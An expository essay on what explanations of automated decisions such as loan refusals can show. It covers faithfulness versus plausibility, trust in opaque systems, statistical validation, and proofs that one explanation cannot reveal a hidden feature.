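# What explanations of automated decisions can and cannot do for trust and validation

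## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and what is it expected to do?

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a person or a case into a decision or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, employers to filter CVs, and schools to look for cheating in exams. Some apply a few rules that a clerk could work through by hand. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives the rule from past cases. The resulting rule may consist of millions of interdependent values that nobody can read as a set of reasons. People turned down by either kind of system often receive an explanation, such as a list of reasons or a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Lawmakers, engineers and the people affected expect these explanations to make the systems easier to check and to trust.

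The provider is the organisation that runs the system and issues its decisions and explanations, for example the bank. The decision subject is the person a decision is about. An auditor is an outside party, such as a regulator, that checks the system or its explanations on behalf of others. The three differ mostly in what they can see. The provider has the software and the records of past cases. A decision subject normally has one decision, her own data and whatever explanation the provider sent her. How much an auditor sees depends on the access the provider grants or the law requires.

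A feature is one item of input, such as income or age. The real basis of a decision is the features and the rule that produced it. The explanation is separate from the real basis and may not match it.

Writers disagree about how good an account of a decision must be to count as an explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, even if it is incorrect or unintelligible. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, set a stricter standard, under which a reason becomes an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. By that standard, a bank that tells an applicant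 that the algorithm put out a "no" has given her a reason but not an explanation. The NIST definition is more convenient because it separates whether something is an explanation from whether it is a good one, but Besold and Uckelman's is closer to what a refused applicant hopes for.

### The forms that explanations take

The most familiar form of explanation is a stated reason or rule. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes sample notices. The longest checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists twenty-three reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and has a blank for any others. The reasons can contain very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time.

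A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its part in the decision. An applicant might see a large negative number beside her savings and a small positive one beside her income.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. The bank can tell her this without disclosing anything about how its system works internally, which makes such explanations attractive to providers.

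Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also produce free-text explanations, a paragraph or two of prose about why a decision was made. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these explanations can be fluent, coherent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output.

In practice, these forms of explanation overlap. For instance, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to write refusal notices that starts from attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the steps: group related features into factors, divide the gap in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and print the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. The applicant sees the reasons but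 not the numbers behind them.

Most methods also deliver an explanation as a single message with no further interaction, as Phillips and colleagues observed in 2021. The alternative is to let people query the system. A query is one input sent to see the system's decision and, where the provider offers one, its explanation.

### What people want explanations for

In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants mentioned that explanations could help people catch errors (such as wrong data behind a poor credit score), expose discrimination in the screening of job applicants, and learn how to raise a credit score. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Participants also associated explanations with a measure of respect. According to Wachter and colleagues, a person subject to a decision needs to understand the reasons for it, be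 able to contest it, and find out what to change to get a better decision next time.

What helps someone get a better decision next time often doesn't help them contest a past one. Recourse means steps that a decision subject can take to get a better decision in future, while contesting means demanding that the provider review or revoke a past decision. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, the two differ in what the applicant presumes. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that the refusal was correct because she would have failed to repay, and she wants to change both that fact and the decision. Someone who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid.

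People need different information to contest a decision than to get a better one next time, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for an internship. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she cannot change her race, but she has strong grounds for a complaint. People cannot alter most of the features that a provider must not use, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Providers also have less reason to volunteer counterfactuals that support a complaint, since doing so may lose them trust or expose them to liability.

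Two further goals are verification, which checks that an explanation is faithful to the real basis of the decision, and validation, which checks that the system's decisions are correct and rest on acceptable grounds. A decision subject can do little of either on her own. Huang and Grote treat the reliability of a whole system as a matter for experts who test, document and monitor it. They put the burden of proof on developers and providers, and on the decision subject only when she contests her own case.

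Researchers disagree about how far explanations of single decisions help people judge the whole system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, holds that explanations let people assess both whether one decision is acceptable and whether the system should be in use at all, so that a group can challenge an unfair policy even where an individual challenge is impossible. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that an explanation of one decision covers only the segment of the model relevant to that case, and is no evidence that the model overall is trustworthy. The two positions are closer than they look, because one explanation that names a forbidden ground can be enough to expose a bad policy, while an innocuous one does not reveal the rest of the policy.

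Explanations are also expected to build trust, which Wachter and colleagues consider essential if society is to accept automated decisions. Phillips and colleagues open their report with the father of one of the authors, a cancer patient who trusted his treatment because his oncologist had explained it in a way he could understand. The doctor's bedside manner won him over, but a doctor with a good bedside manner can still recommend a bad treatment. Trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the system deserves it, and an explanation can raise someone's trust without adding to that evidence. Misplaced trust can lead to overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

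### Plausible, faithful and right

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. For some years the field tended to blur the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected to this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful by reading it more closely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not have needed an explanation.

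A third question is whether the decision itself is right. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy". An explanation may be accurate or inaccurate about how a system reached its decision, whether or not the decision is correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues separate three levels of "right", which are easiest to see in lending. Let *y* = 1 if the applicant would repay and *y* = 0 if she would not. The lender would like to know *y* but cannot observe it.

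- The *normatively correct* decision is simply *y*. The lender approves exactly those who would repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision goes by probability. The lender picks a threshold τ and approves an applicant with features *x* if P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > τ.
- The *actual* decision uses the system's estimate of that probability, and the features on file, which may contain mistakes. The lender approves if the estimate exceeds τ.

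Suppose the approval threshold τ is a 0.9 probability of repayment, and 95 of every 100 applicants with a certain record repay. Approving all 100 is epistemically correct because their probability of repayment, 0.95, is above the threshold, but it is normatively incorrect for the five who don't repay. A lender that accepts the threshold also accepts those five errors.

These definitions measure the lender against its own aims, as Freiesleben and colleagues intend. A decision can meet all of them and still rest on grounds that the law or ordinary fairness rules out. A right decision is one that is correct and rests on acceptable grounds, so validation has to check both.

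An explanation can be plausible or faithful, and the decision it explains can be right, but any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a bank might turn a man down because his file records a default by someone else with the same name, and tell him that the default was the reason. The explanation is faithful and plausible to him, but the decision is wrong.

In another case, a woman asks several lenders for quotes before she applies, and then learns that the number of recent inquiries on her credit report counted against her. The CFPB forms list this as a standard reason. She finds it absurd because she was only comparing prices. Yet the system may have used exactly this reason, on permitted grounds, and she may be someone who would not have repaid. If so, the explanation is faithful and the decision is right, but the explanation is not plausible to her.

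The remaining case comes from the CFPB's instructions. Some lenders consider references from banks but disregard those from finance companies. If such a lender ticks "insufficient credit references" on the notice, the applicant will probably believe it and the refusal may be sound, but the lender has given a reason it did not use. The CFPB wants the notice to say "insufficient bank references" instead.

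An explanation that helps people tell good answers from bad ones may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights parts of the text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is incorrect. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the system when it is correct and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system arrived at any answer.

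Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and it depends on how one interprets the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues note that a stated reason can mean that the outcome would have been different without a feature (dependence) or that the feature is enough to produce the outcome (sufficiency). The same reason can be true on one reading and false on the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a language model's explanation is faithful, based on whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

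### A refused loan

A small example makes these distinctions concrete. A lender uses the following rule:

> Approve if income is at least 30,000, **and** either savings are at least 20,000 **or** age is under 60.

An applicant is 62 years old and has an income of 32,000 and savings of 12,000. Her income is high enough, but her savings are too low for the first alternative and she is too old for the second, so the lender refuses her. The notice reads, "your savings are below 20,000".

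She finds this convincing, for decent reasons. She can check the figure against her bank statement and see that it is correct, and a careful lender ought to consider savings. The notice is also more specific than many real ones because it includes a threshold, from which she can work out that she is 8,000 short. If she takes it to mean that 20,000 in savings would have got her the loan, she is right.

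Psychologists have found that people can be satisfied with much less. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes work by Langer and colleagues on "placebic" information, which found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept one that tells them almost nothing, and examine its content closely only if something prompts them to. A refused loan may well prompt a closer look, but in this case that would not help her, because the notice contains no false statement.

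The explanation leaves out her age. If she had been 59, with the same income and the same 12,000 in savings, the lender would have approved her. The refusal did depend on her low savings, as the explanation says, but low savings alone were not sufficient, because they lead to a refusal only for applicants aged 60 or over. If a 45-year-old colleague with identical finances asked her whether to apply, she would wrongly advise against it.

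The omission could also keep her from contesting the refusal. US credit regulations (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*) allow a statistically sound scoring system to take age into account, but require it to treat applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. This lender's rule treats them less favourably, so in the United States she would have grounds to contest it, but the notice gives her a savings target and no reason to ask about her age.

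## Can people have good reason to trust a system that nobody can explain?

The refused applicant's notice was true but hid the role of her age. Since an explanation can be true and still hide something important, perhaps she should ask for something else, such as proof that the lender's system is usually right. People trust medicines on roughly that basis, though few could say how the medicines work. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody, including the developers, can explain how a system reaches its decisions.

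### Trust and reliance

The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Relying on something means expecting it to keep performing as it has. A driver feels disappointed when her car won't start, but she feels betrayed when a friend gives away her secret, because she expected the friend to care about her. Philosophers differ on whether the extra factor is the friend's goodwill, a commitment the friend has made, or her willingness to do what someone is counting on her to do.

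Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified.

Software cannot earn trust if trust requires goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues this about diagnosis, on the grounds that an AI system, however reliable, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Other philosophers use weaker notions of trust. *Caveat usor* (2023) treats one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether the thing is doing its job. Durán and Pozzi describe an account by Philip Nickel, on which a doctor trusts a program when she gives it authority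 over a question she would otherwise have settled herself and expects it to work as it should, which its designers have a duty to ensure.

### Baron's argument and the replies to it

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, uses the difference between strong and weak notions against the common claim that people can trust AI only if it is explainable. The argument has two premises:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require explainability, but those kinds are not appropriate for AI.
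2. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require it.

Baron concludes that the kind of trust in AI that matters does not require explainability. He explained his reasoning in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme *Philosopher's Zone*. Suppose someone trusts her neighbour to look after her cat, and expects him to do it out of goodwill. For that trust to be reasonable, she has to understand why he acts as he does. Trusting an AI system in this way would require the same understanding, but Baron thinks it is a mistake to expect goodwill from current systems, because they don't have minds capable of it.

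For the second premise, Baron first considers reliance. Doctors in several countries can compare a program's diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have, without looking inside the program. He then imagines that someone finds an alien device in a field and it recommends recipes she likes. After enough good recipes, she may reasonably rely on it, even if nobody could explain it in principle. An unquestioning attitude requires only that she also stop worrying, and a long record of good recipes seems to be reason enough for that. Baron grants that explanations make reliance easier, and that a society might have moral reasons to prefer systems it can understand, even if that means some loss of efficiency.

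Ning Fan replied in the same journal that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) sided with Baron, arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable systems on a sound inductive basis is stronger than Fan holds.

A hundred good recipes from the device are decent inductive evidence that the next will be good for the same person, but poor evidence that it will suit her guest with a nut allergy. Someone who understood how the device chose ingredients would know whether the allergy mattered, but its finder can only guess. Opacity makes it hard to tell which new cases a record applies to, and this seems to be the best reason for siding with Fan. Still, within the conditions people have tested, the device's record counts for as much as any other instrument's would, and they can extend it by testing more.

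A different kind of case is harder for Baron's argument. *Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on a rival theory, describes systems that reliably do their job but are untrustworthy because the job conflicts with the interests of the person asked to trust them. Imagine a lender whose system picks out applicants likely to pay the most in late fees. Its record could be excellent by the lender's measure, but an applicant would be unwise to trust it on that basis. She needs to know what the system is good at, which still takes less than an explanation of how it works. The lender could publish the system's goal and measure of success without explaining its inner workings.

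Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar conclusion by separating motivating reasons, which actually produced a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. They argue that an explanation needs motivating reasons, which explanation algorithms fail to provide, while a justification needs only normative ones, and that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The refused loan shows a difficulty with this argument. A lender can give good normative reasons for considering savings, but the rule also used age, and no one can justify a condition without knowing it is there. With an opaque model, the lender would have to find the condition by testing.

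Baron accepts that stronger trust can apply when we consider the people around the system. A borrower can expect good faith from the lender and the developers, and can blame them if they show none. Durán and Pozzi cite Joanna Bryson, who warns that talk of trusting AI lets companies shift responsibility onto their software. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen that developers can carry that responsibility even for an opaque system, and adds that conclusions from induction always carry some risk of error, including in science done entirely by people. Developers can vouch for how they tested the system and where they allowed its use, though not for each step of a calculation they don't understand.

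### Reliability without opening the box

Durán and Pozzi think researchers should work out how to establish reliability before arguing about goodwill. They compare two approaches, transparency and "computational reliabilism", which Durán helped to develop.

Their main objection to transparency is that it leads to a regress. Researchers often explain an opaque model with a second, simpler program, called an explainer. That explainer may be biased or incomplete, or may favour the company that supplied it, so someone has to check it with a third program, and so on. Either the checking never ends or people accept some explainer on faith. The argument is sound against anyone who checks explanations only with more explanations. But if an explainer reports that savings decided a case, a tester can change the savings figure and see whether the decision changes, without another explainer.

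The second objection is harder to answer, because a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. A program may show that it classified a harmless mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm.

According to computational reliabilism, even when nobody can explain how a system works, users are justified in believing its output if the process behind it gives scientifically valid results more often than not. The evidence for this reliability comes from the system's technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice behind it, and its acceptance by communities that have examined and disputed its results. New drugs are assessed in a similar way, through clinical trials, scientific debate and approval by a regulator.

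Durán and Pozzi also raise two problems for this view. First, a diagnostic system can miss one patient's cancer and still count as reliable, and it is unclear whether doctors may keep using it after that. Second, testers rarely have every relevant indicator, so they may give too much weight to the few they have.

A notorious neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of 95%, shows the value of the wider evidence. Durán and Pozzi call the network reliable but say that nobody can trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reads computational reliabilism more strictly. On that reading, the network is unreliable because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Both objections require knowing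 only that the network's input is a face. If the input were a credit file with several hundred features, a list of them would not show which ones mattered.

### What a track record can establish

The usual way to validate a machine-learning system is to hold back some past cases during training and then see how well the system decides them. Huang and Grote set out the reasoning. Developers want to know the true risk, which is the system's expected error in use. They estimate it by the empirical risk, its average error on known cases. If every error counts equally, then for a system *f* and *n* held-out cases

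> true risk = P(*f*(*X*) ≠ *Y*), and empirical risk = (number of wrong decisions) / *n*.

A system *f*'s performance on test cases is a good estimate of its performance on future cases if the test is large enough and the future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. The calculation doesn't use any information about how *f* works, so on this approach opacity makes no difference.

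Suppose a benefits office uses a system to decide whether claimants qualify for a payment. The office draws 3,000 past claims at random, has experienced staff work out the right answer to each, and finds that the system decided all of them correctly. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher error rate. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* tests without an error is about 3/*n*.

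"95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate of 0.1% or more would pass a test like this at most one time in twenty. The claim fails if the office tested several versions and reported only one that passed. If it tested twenty versions, each with an error rate of 0.1%, it could expect about one to pass by luck.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the system decided a particular claim correctly. If the office decides 500,000 claims a year, an error rate of 0.1% means 500 wrong decisions, and the office could give all 500 people the same assurance about the system's record. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose one claimant in 2,000 has a pension from abroad and the system gets all of these claims wrong. That adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random test of 3,000 claims has about a 22% chance of including none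 of them. A claimant with a foreign pension therefore has good reason to ask about her own case, however good the system's record is.

The same arithmetic limits what the test can show about fairness. If only 30 of the 3,000 claims came from members of a minority, finding no errors in those 30 would rule out only error rates above about 9.5% for that group, at 95% confidence. The office could fix this by testing more claims from the group. As Buijsman reports, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that comparing outcomes in this way is enough to find discrimination, without anyone having to explain the model.

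They are not enough if the office measures the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention systems that used health costs to stand for health needs, which costs may not capture well. A system can predict costs perfectly and still send help to the wrong patients. The lender's age rule is a simpler case of the same problem. If the lender's written policy contained the age condition, testers who compared the system's decisions with that policy would find no errors.

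People who rely on test results also have to assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. But applicants and laws change, and providers move systems to new places. Tesla's driving software once misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Buijsman notes that people generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the systems well enough to anticipate them.

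Providers therefore need to keep checking after deployment. The benefits office could have staff recheck a random sample of decisions every month and look for claims unlike any in the original test. Checking is harder for a lender, which learns whether borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have, so mistaken refusals can go on for years without appearing in its figures.

This need for monitoring is in tension with the weaker notions of trust. Durán and Pozzi describe a proposal by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues that trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it, while *Caveat usor* warns against ever trusting AI blindly. The conflict eases if some people trust the system while others monitor it. A claimant can reasonably stop questioning the system because the office, or an auditor, keeps checking it. If they stop too, the old test results gradually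 cease to support her trust.

### Faults that accuracy tests miss

A model can also do well on a test for a bad reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, gives the best-known example, a program that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. Feature attributions, drawn as heat maps over the pictures, showed that the program relied heavily on a small source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The program no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. The accuracy test had missed this because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

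Explanations are most useful in validation when they reveal such a cue. A list of the features that mattered can suggest which future cases the model will get wrong, whereas an accuracy figure measures only its mistakes on the test cases. An explanation can also remove a suspicion, for example that a model judged someone by his country of origin. Durán and Pozzi describe a young man from Vietnam whom a model classified as having a low income despite large capital gains. An attribution report listed his marital status, relationship and education as the main reasons, not his country of origin.

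Huang and Grote report the reply that explanations serve best as a sanity check, and that developers have more efficient remedies, such as preparing the data better or detecting inputs unlike those in training. The horse program supports this to some extent, since cropping the pictures or testing on another collection could have revealed its reliance on the tag. Outside testing did expose a fault in a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, whose network for detecting pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Heat maps then helped to identify one of the cues the network used, the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

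Testing on outside data is probably the better first step, because it measures how much harm a fault does. But such data must be available, and testers need some idea of how future cases might differ. An explanation can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. This works best where a person can easily recognise an irrelevant cue. Anyone can see that a source tag is not part of a horse, but "length of residence" in a credit file might be a sensible sign of stability or a stand-in for something the lender is not allowed to use. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, adds that many methods make a model's computations more visible without establishing what it has learned. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) recommends combining explanations with validation, which seems right because the two fail in different ways.

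### Do people meet the same standard?

Loan officers and doctors cannot fully explain their decisions either. Huang and Grote cite John Zerilli and colleagues among the critics who see a double standard in expecting fuller explanations from software. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), on military systems, calls humans "fundamentally opaque" and considers most forms of trust in an opaque system achievable if testers have tried it in many conditions and it has always worked as intended. The bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that a hospital that picks a less accurate program because it is easier to explain may leave diseases undiagnosed.

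Buijsman replies that imperfect reasons are still useful. When a doctor gives her reasons, a colleague can judge them and a patient can dispute them, and people would be unlikely to go to this trouble if it did not improve decisions. A program's accuracy also does not determine how good the final decisions are, since people often ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, arguments about outcomes give no reason to reject it. The remaining arguments concern how institutions ought to treat people, including their chance to speak for themselves and challenge a decision.

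The charge of a double standard is also weaker in some fields than in others. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a clerk or a program made the decision, so an applicant who asks for reasons is not making a new demand. Scale also matters, because a loan officer with an odd prejudice affects only the people who come to her desk, and they can try another branch, whereas a fault in a bank's model affects every applicant to whom it applies. And if people and programs should face equal demands, employers ought to test their loan officers on held-out cases too.

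Some providers can avoid the choice. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee evaluates the rest without the system's help, so claimants who are turned down can get reasons from the person who rejected their claim. For the automatic payments, the insurer relies on the system's record and regular checks. A lender could similarly let its system approve loans but never refuse them, although a loan, unlike a paid insurance claim, may harm the recipient if she can't afford to repay it.

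## Why can one explanation not show that it matches the real basis of a decision?

A refused applicant usually sees only one decision and one explanation. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that this is never enough to tell whether the provider used a feature it wanted to hide.

Their analogy is a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of the colour of their skin. Because this is illegal, he hides it and gives another reason that the person is likely to accept. "He can tell you that you wore the wrong shoes," the two researchers said in Kayser-Bril's (2019) interview, *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*. A guest told that the club doesn't allow white shoes can see that his own are white, but from the pavement he can't see whether people inside are wearing white shoes too.

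### What a lone recipient can check

Le Merrer and Trédan divide the features into legitimate ones, which the provider is willing to name, and hidden ones, which it wants to leave out of its explanations. The provider may hide a feature because the law forbids using it, or because it wants to protect a trade secret, avoid bad press or stop applicants from gaming the system.

Write an input as *x* = (*l*, *h*), where *l* stands for the values of the legitimate features and *h* for the values of the hidden ones. A classifier is a rule *C* that assigns a decision to every input, here simply yes or no. It is legitimate if changing the hidden features alone never changes the decision:

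> *C*(*l*, *h*) = *C*(*l*, *h*′) for every *l* and every pair of values *h* and *h*′.

If age is a hidden feature, the lender's rule from the earlier example is not legitimate, because changing the applicant's age alone could change the decision. The definition is narrow, since a rule that used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity would count as legitimate as long as the provider was willing to name postcodes.

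The proof also needs a definition of an explanation, which Le Merrer and Trédan treat as a claim that *a* implies *b*, so whenever the reason *a* holds, the decision is *b*. Such an explanation would be very useful if it were true. If everyone in white shoes really is turned away, whatever their skin colour, then a guest in white shoes knows that a different skin colour would not have got him in.

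Someone given a reason for a decision about them can check that the reason is true of them and that it fits the decision, since a reason for approval can hardly explain a refusal. But they can't check that the same reason leads to the same decision in every case, because they have seen only their own.

### The proof for a single explanation

Suppose an applicant whose legitimate features have the values *l* receives the decision *y*.

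1. Some legitimate rule gives *y* for *l*. If *y* is a refusal, one such rule refuses people with exactly her legitimate values and approves everyone else.
2. An honest provider could be using that rule. Its explanation would mention only legitimate features, would be true of her and would fit the decision.
3. Another provider, whose rule depends on hidden features, could make the same decision about her and send her the same explanation.
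4. She has the same evidence in both situations, so any test she applies to it must give the same verdict on both providers, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

Her expertise makes no difference, because an expert who received the same letter would have the same evidence.

Le Merrer and Trédan also count how many legitimate rules fit the applicant's decision. Each legitimate rule has an opposite that reverses every decision. Exactly one rule in each pair gives *y* for this applicant, so half of all legitimate rules fit her decision. If the legitimate features can take *N* combinations of values, there are 2ᴺ legitimate rules, and 2ᴺ⁻¹ of them fit.

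Suppose a lender looks only at whether income reaches 30,000 and whether savings reach 20,000. There are four combinations and therefore sixteen possible rules, eight of which refuse an applicant with enough income but too little in savings. Her refusal therefore rules out only half of the rules. That fraction doesn't estimate how likely a provider is to be honest, because some of the remaining eight rules are absurd, such as refusing everyone with a high income. The stated reason, that her savings were too low, appears to rule out more, since only four of the sixteen rules refuse everyone with savings below 20,000. But she can discard the other twelve only if the reason holds as a general rule, which is what she wanted to find out.

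Le Merrer and Trédan accept that a rule that singles out one person may seem like a cheat, because its natural explanation would be "because it is you". They show that more natural rules exist when the real rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In their example, a club turns away a disguised guest over 60 and cites the disguise, although it admits disguised guests under 60.

### Two rules behind one refusal

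The refused loan has the same structure. At least two rules fit the notice "your savings are below 20,000":

> **Rule A.** Approve if income is at least 30,000, and either savings are at least 20,000 or age is under 60.
>
> **Rule B.** Approve if income is at least 30,000 and savings are at least 20,000.

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 62, income 32,000, savings 12,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
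| The same, but with savings of 20,000 | Approve | Approve |
| The same as the first, but aged 45 | Approve | Refuse |

Rule A is the real one, but the applicant knows only the first row. If she saved another 8,000 and applied again, she would learn the second row, which is also the same under both rules. The rules differ only in the third row, and to see that row, she would need someone else's decision or another query about a younger applicant.

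A third rule, which approved men with low savings but not women, would also fit her refusal and the notice. So even if she felt sure that the lender had left something out, she couldn't tell whether to complain about her age or her sex.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer a way to measure the difference between the rules. They call an explanation sufficient to the extent that other cases with the stated property get the same decision. If a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, then it should give that label to every photograph with a zebra in it, even where it cites a different reason. For a decision *y*,

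> sufficiency = P(*C*(*X*) = *y* | the stated reason is true of *X*).

Suppose 1,000 people apply who have enough income but savings below 20,000, and 100 of them are 60 or older. Under Rule B, the lender refuses all 1,000, so the explanation "your savings are below 20,000" has a sufficiency of 100%. Under Rule A, the lender refuses only the 100 older applicants, so the sufficiency is 10%.

Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, the extent to which people who receive the same explanation get the same decision. Here it is 100% under either rule, because the lender sends this notice only to people it refuses. All 100 older applicants could compare their letters without finding a contradiction. Sufficiency also depends on the population. In a pensioners' club whose members are all over 60, the notice would be perfectly sufficient under Rule A as well, so an applicant who asked only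 friends of her own age would be reassured.

### The same problem without a liar

Even if the lender's staff believed that the notice covered everything important, the applicant could not tell Rule A from Rule B. Philosophers call this underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which credits the idea to W. V. Quine, describes it as several incompatible explanations fitting all the available evidence equally well. A single observation is an extreme case, much as many different lines can be drawn through one point.

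People assume more about a model than one explanation shows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes two models that give the same person the same counterfactual explanation. In the first, inputs close to the counterfactual also get the better decision. In the second, only a tiny region around the counterfactual gets the better decision, and a slight further change brings back the original one. A loan applicant who learned that savings of 20,000 would have been enough would probably assume that 21,000 would be enough too. To justify that assumption, she would need to know more about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with only a few questions.

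Even a large number of decisions may not reveal the reasons behind them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used the same diabetes data to train a linear regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but when the researchers applied the same attribution method to both, the explanations differed even for a person on whom the models agreed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on new cases.

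The lender has a similar problem when it chooses a model. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that several incompatible models may fit its past cases and its knowledge of lending equally well. Developers mostly choose by performance on held-out cases, which cannot decide between models that perform equally well. If two equally good models disagree about an applicant, at least one is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it picked, the amount of such disagreement sets a minimum probability that a decision can be challenged as epistemically incorrect. The applicant might have a strong case on these grounds, but she wouldn't learn from a faithful explanation of the chosen model that a rival model would have approved her.

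Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no unique "true reason" for a decision. A calculation did produce the decision, but any short account must leave most of it out, and there is no mathematical rule for what to keep. This argument is persuasive for questions of degree, such as whether income counted for more than savings. It is less persuasive for questions such as whether the model would have approved the same applicant at 59, which has a definite answer however complicated the model is. Even honest providers must therefore choose how to explain a decision, and some methods work poorly for them.

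### Where the assumptions hold

The proof concerns cases where the recipient has no reason to trust the provider, cannot inspect the model, and receives explanations worded as general rules.

Distrust is reasonable in what Bordt and colleagues call adversarial contexts, where the two sides have opposing interests, as when a lender expects a refused applicant to contest its decision. There is more reason for distrust when the two sides deal with each other only once. A doctor who gives false reasons risks losing the patient's trust over the following years, but a lender may never hear from a refused applicant again. An honest lender's explanation may well be faithful, but the applicant would then be relying on the lender's honesty, and she would need evidence of that from somewhere other than the explanation.

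A company that inspects its own model normally faces neither the distrust nor the lack of access. Its developers want to find the model's faults and can run it on as many inputs as they like. A developer at the lender who doubted the notice could change the applicant's age and run the model again. She could also test the stated reason on other files instead of assuming it was a general rule. The result is therefore no argument against using explanations for debugging, as in the case of the program that recognised horses by a source tag. A lender that rents its model from another company and can reach it only over a network is in a weaker position, closer to the applicant's.

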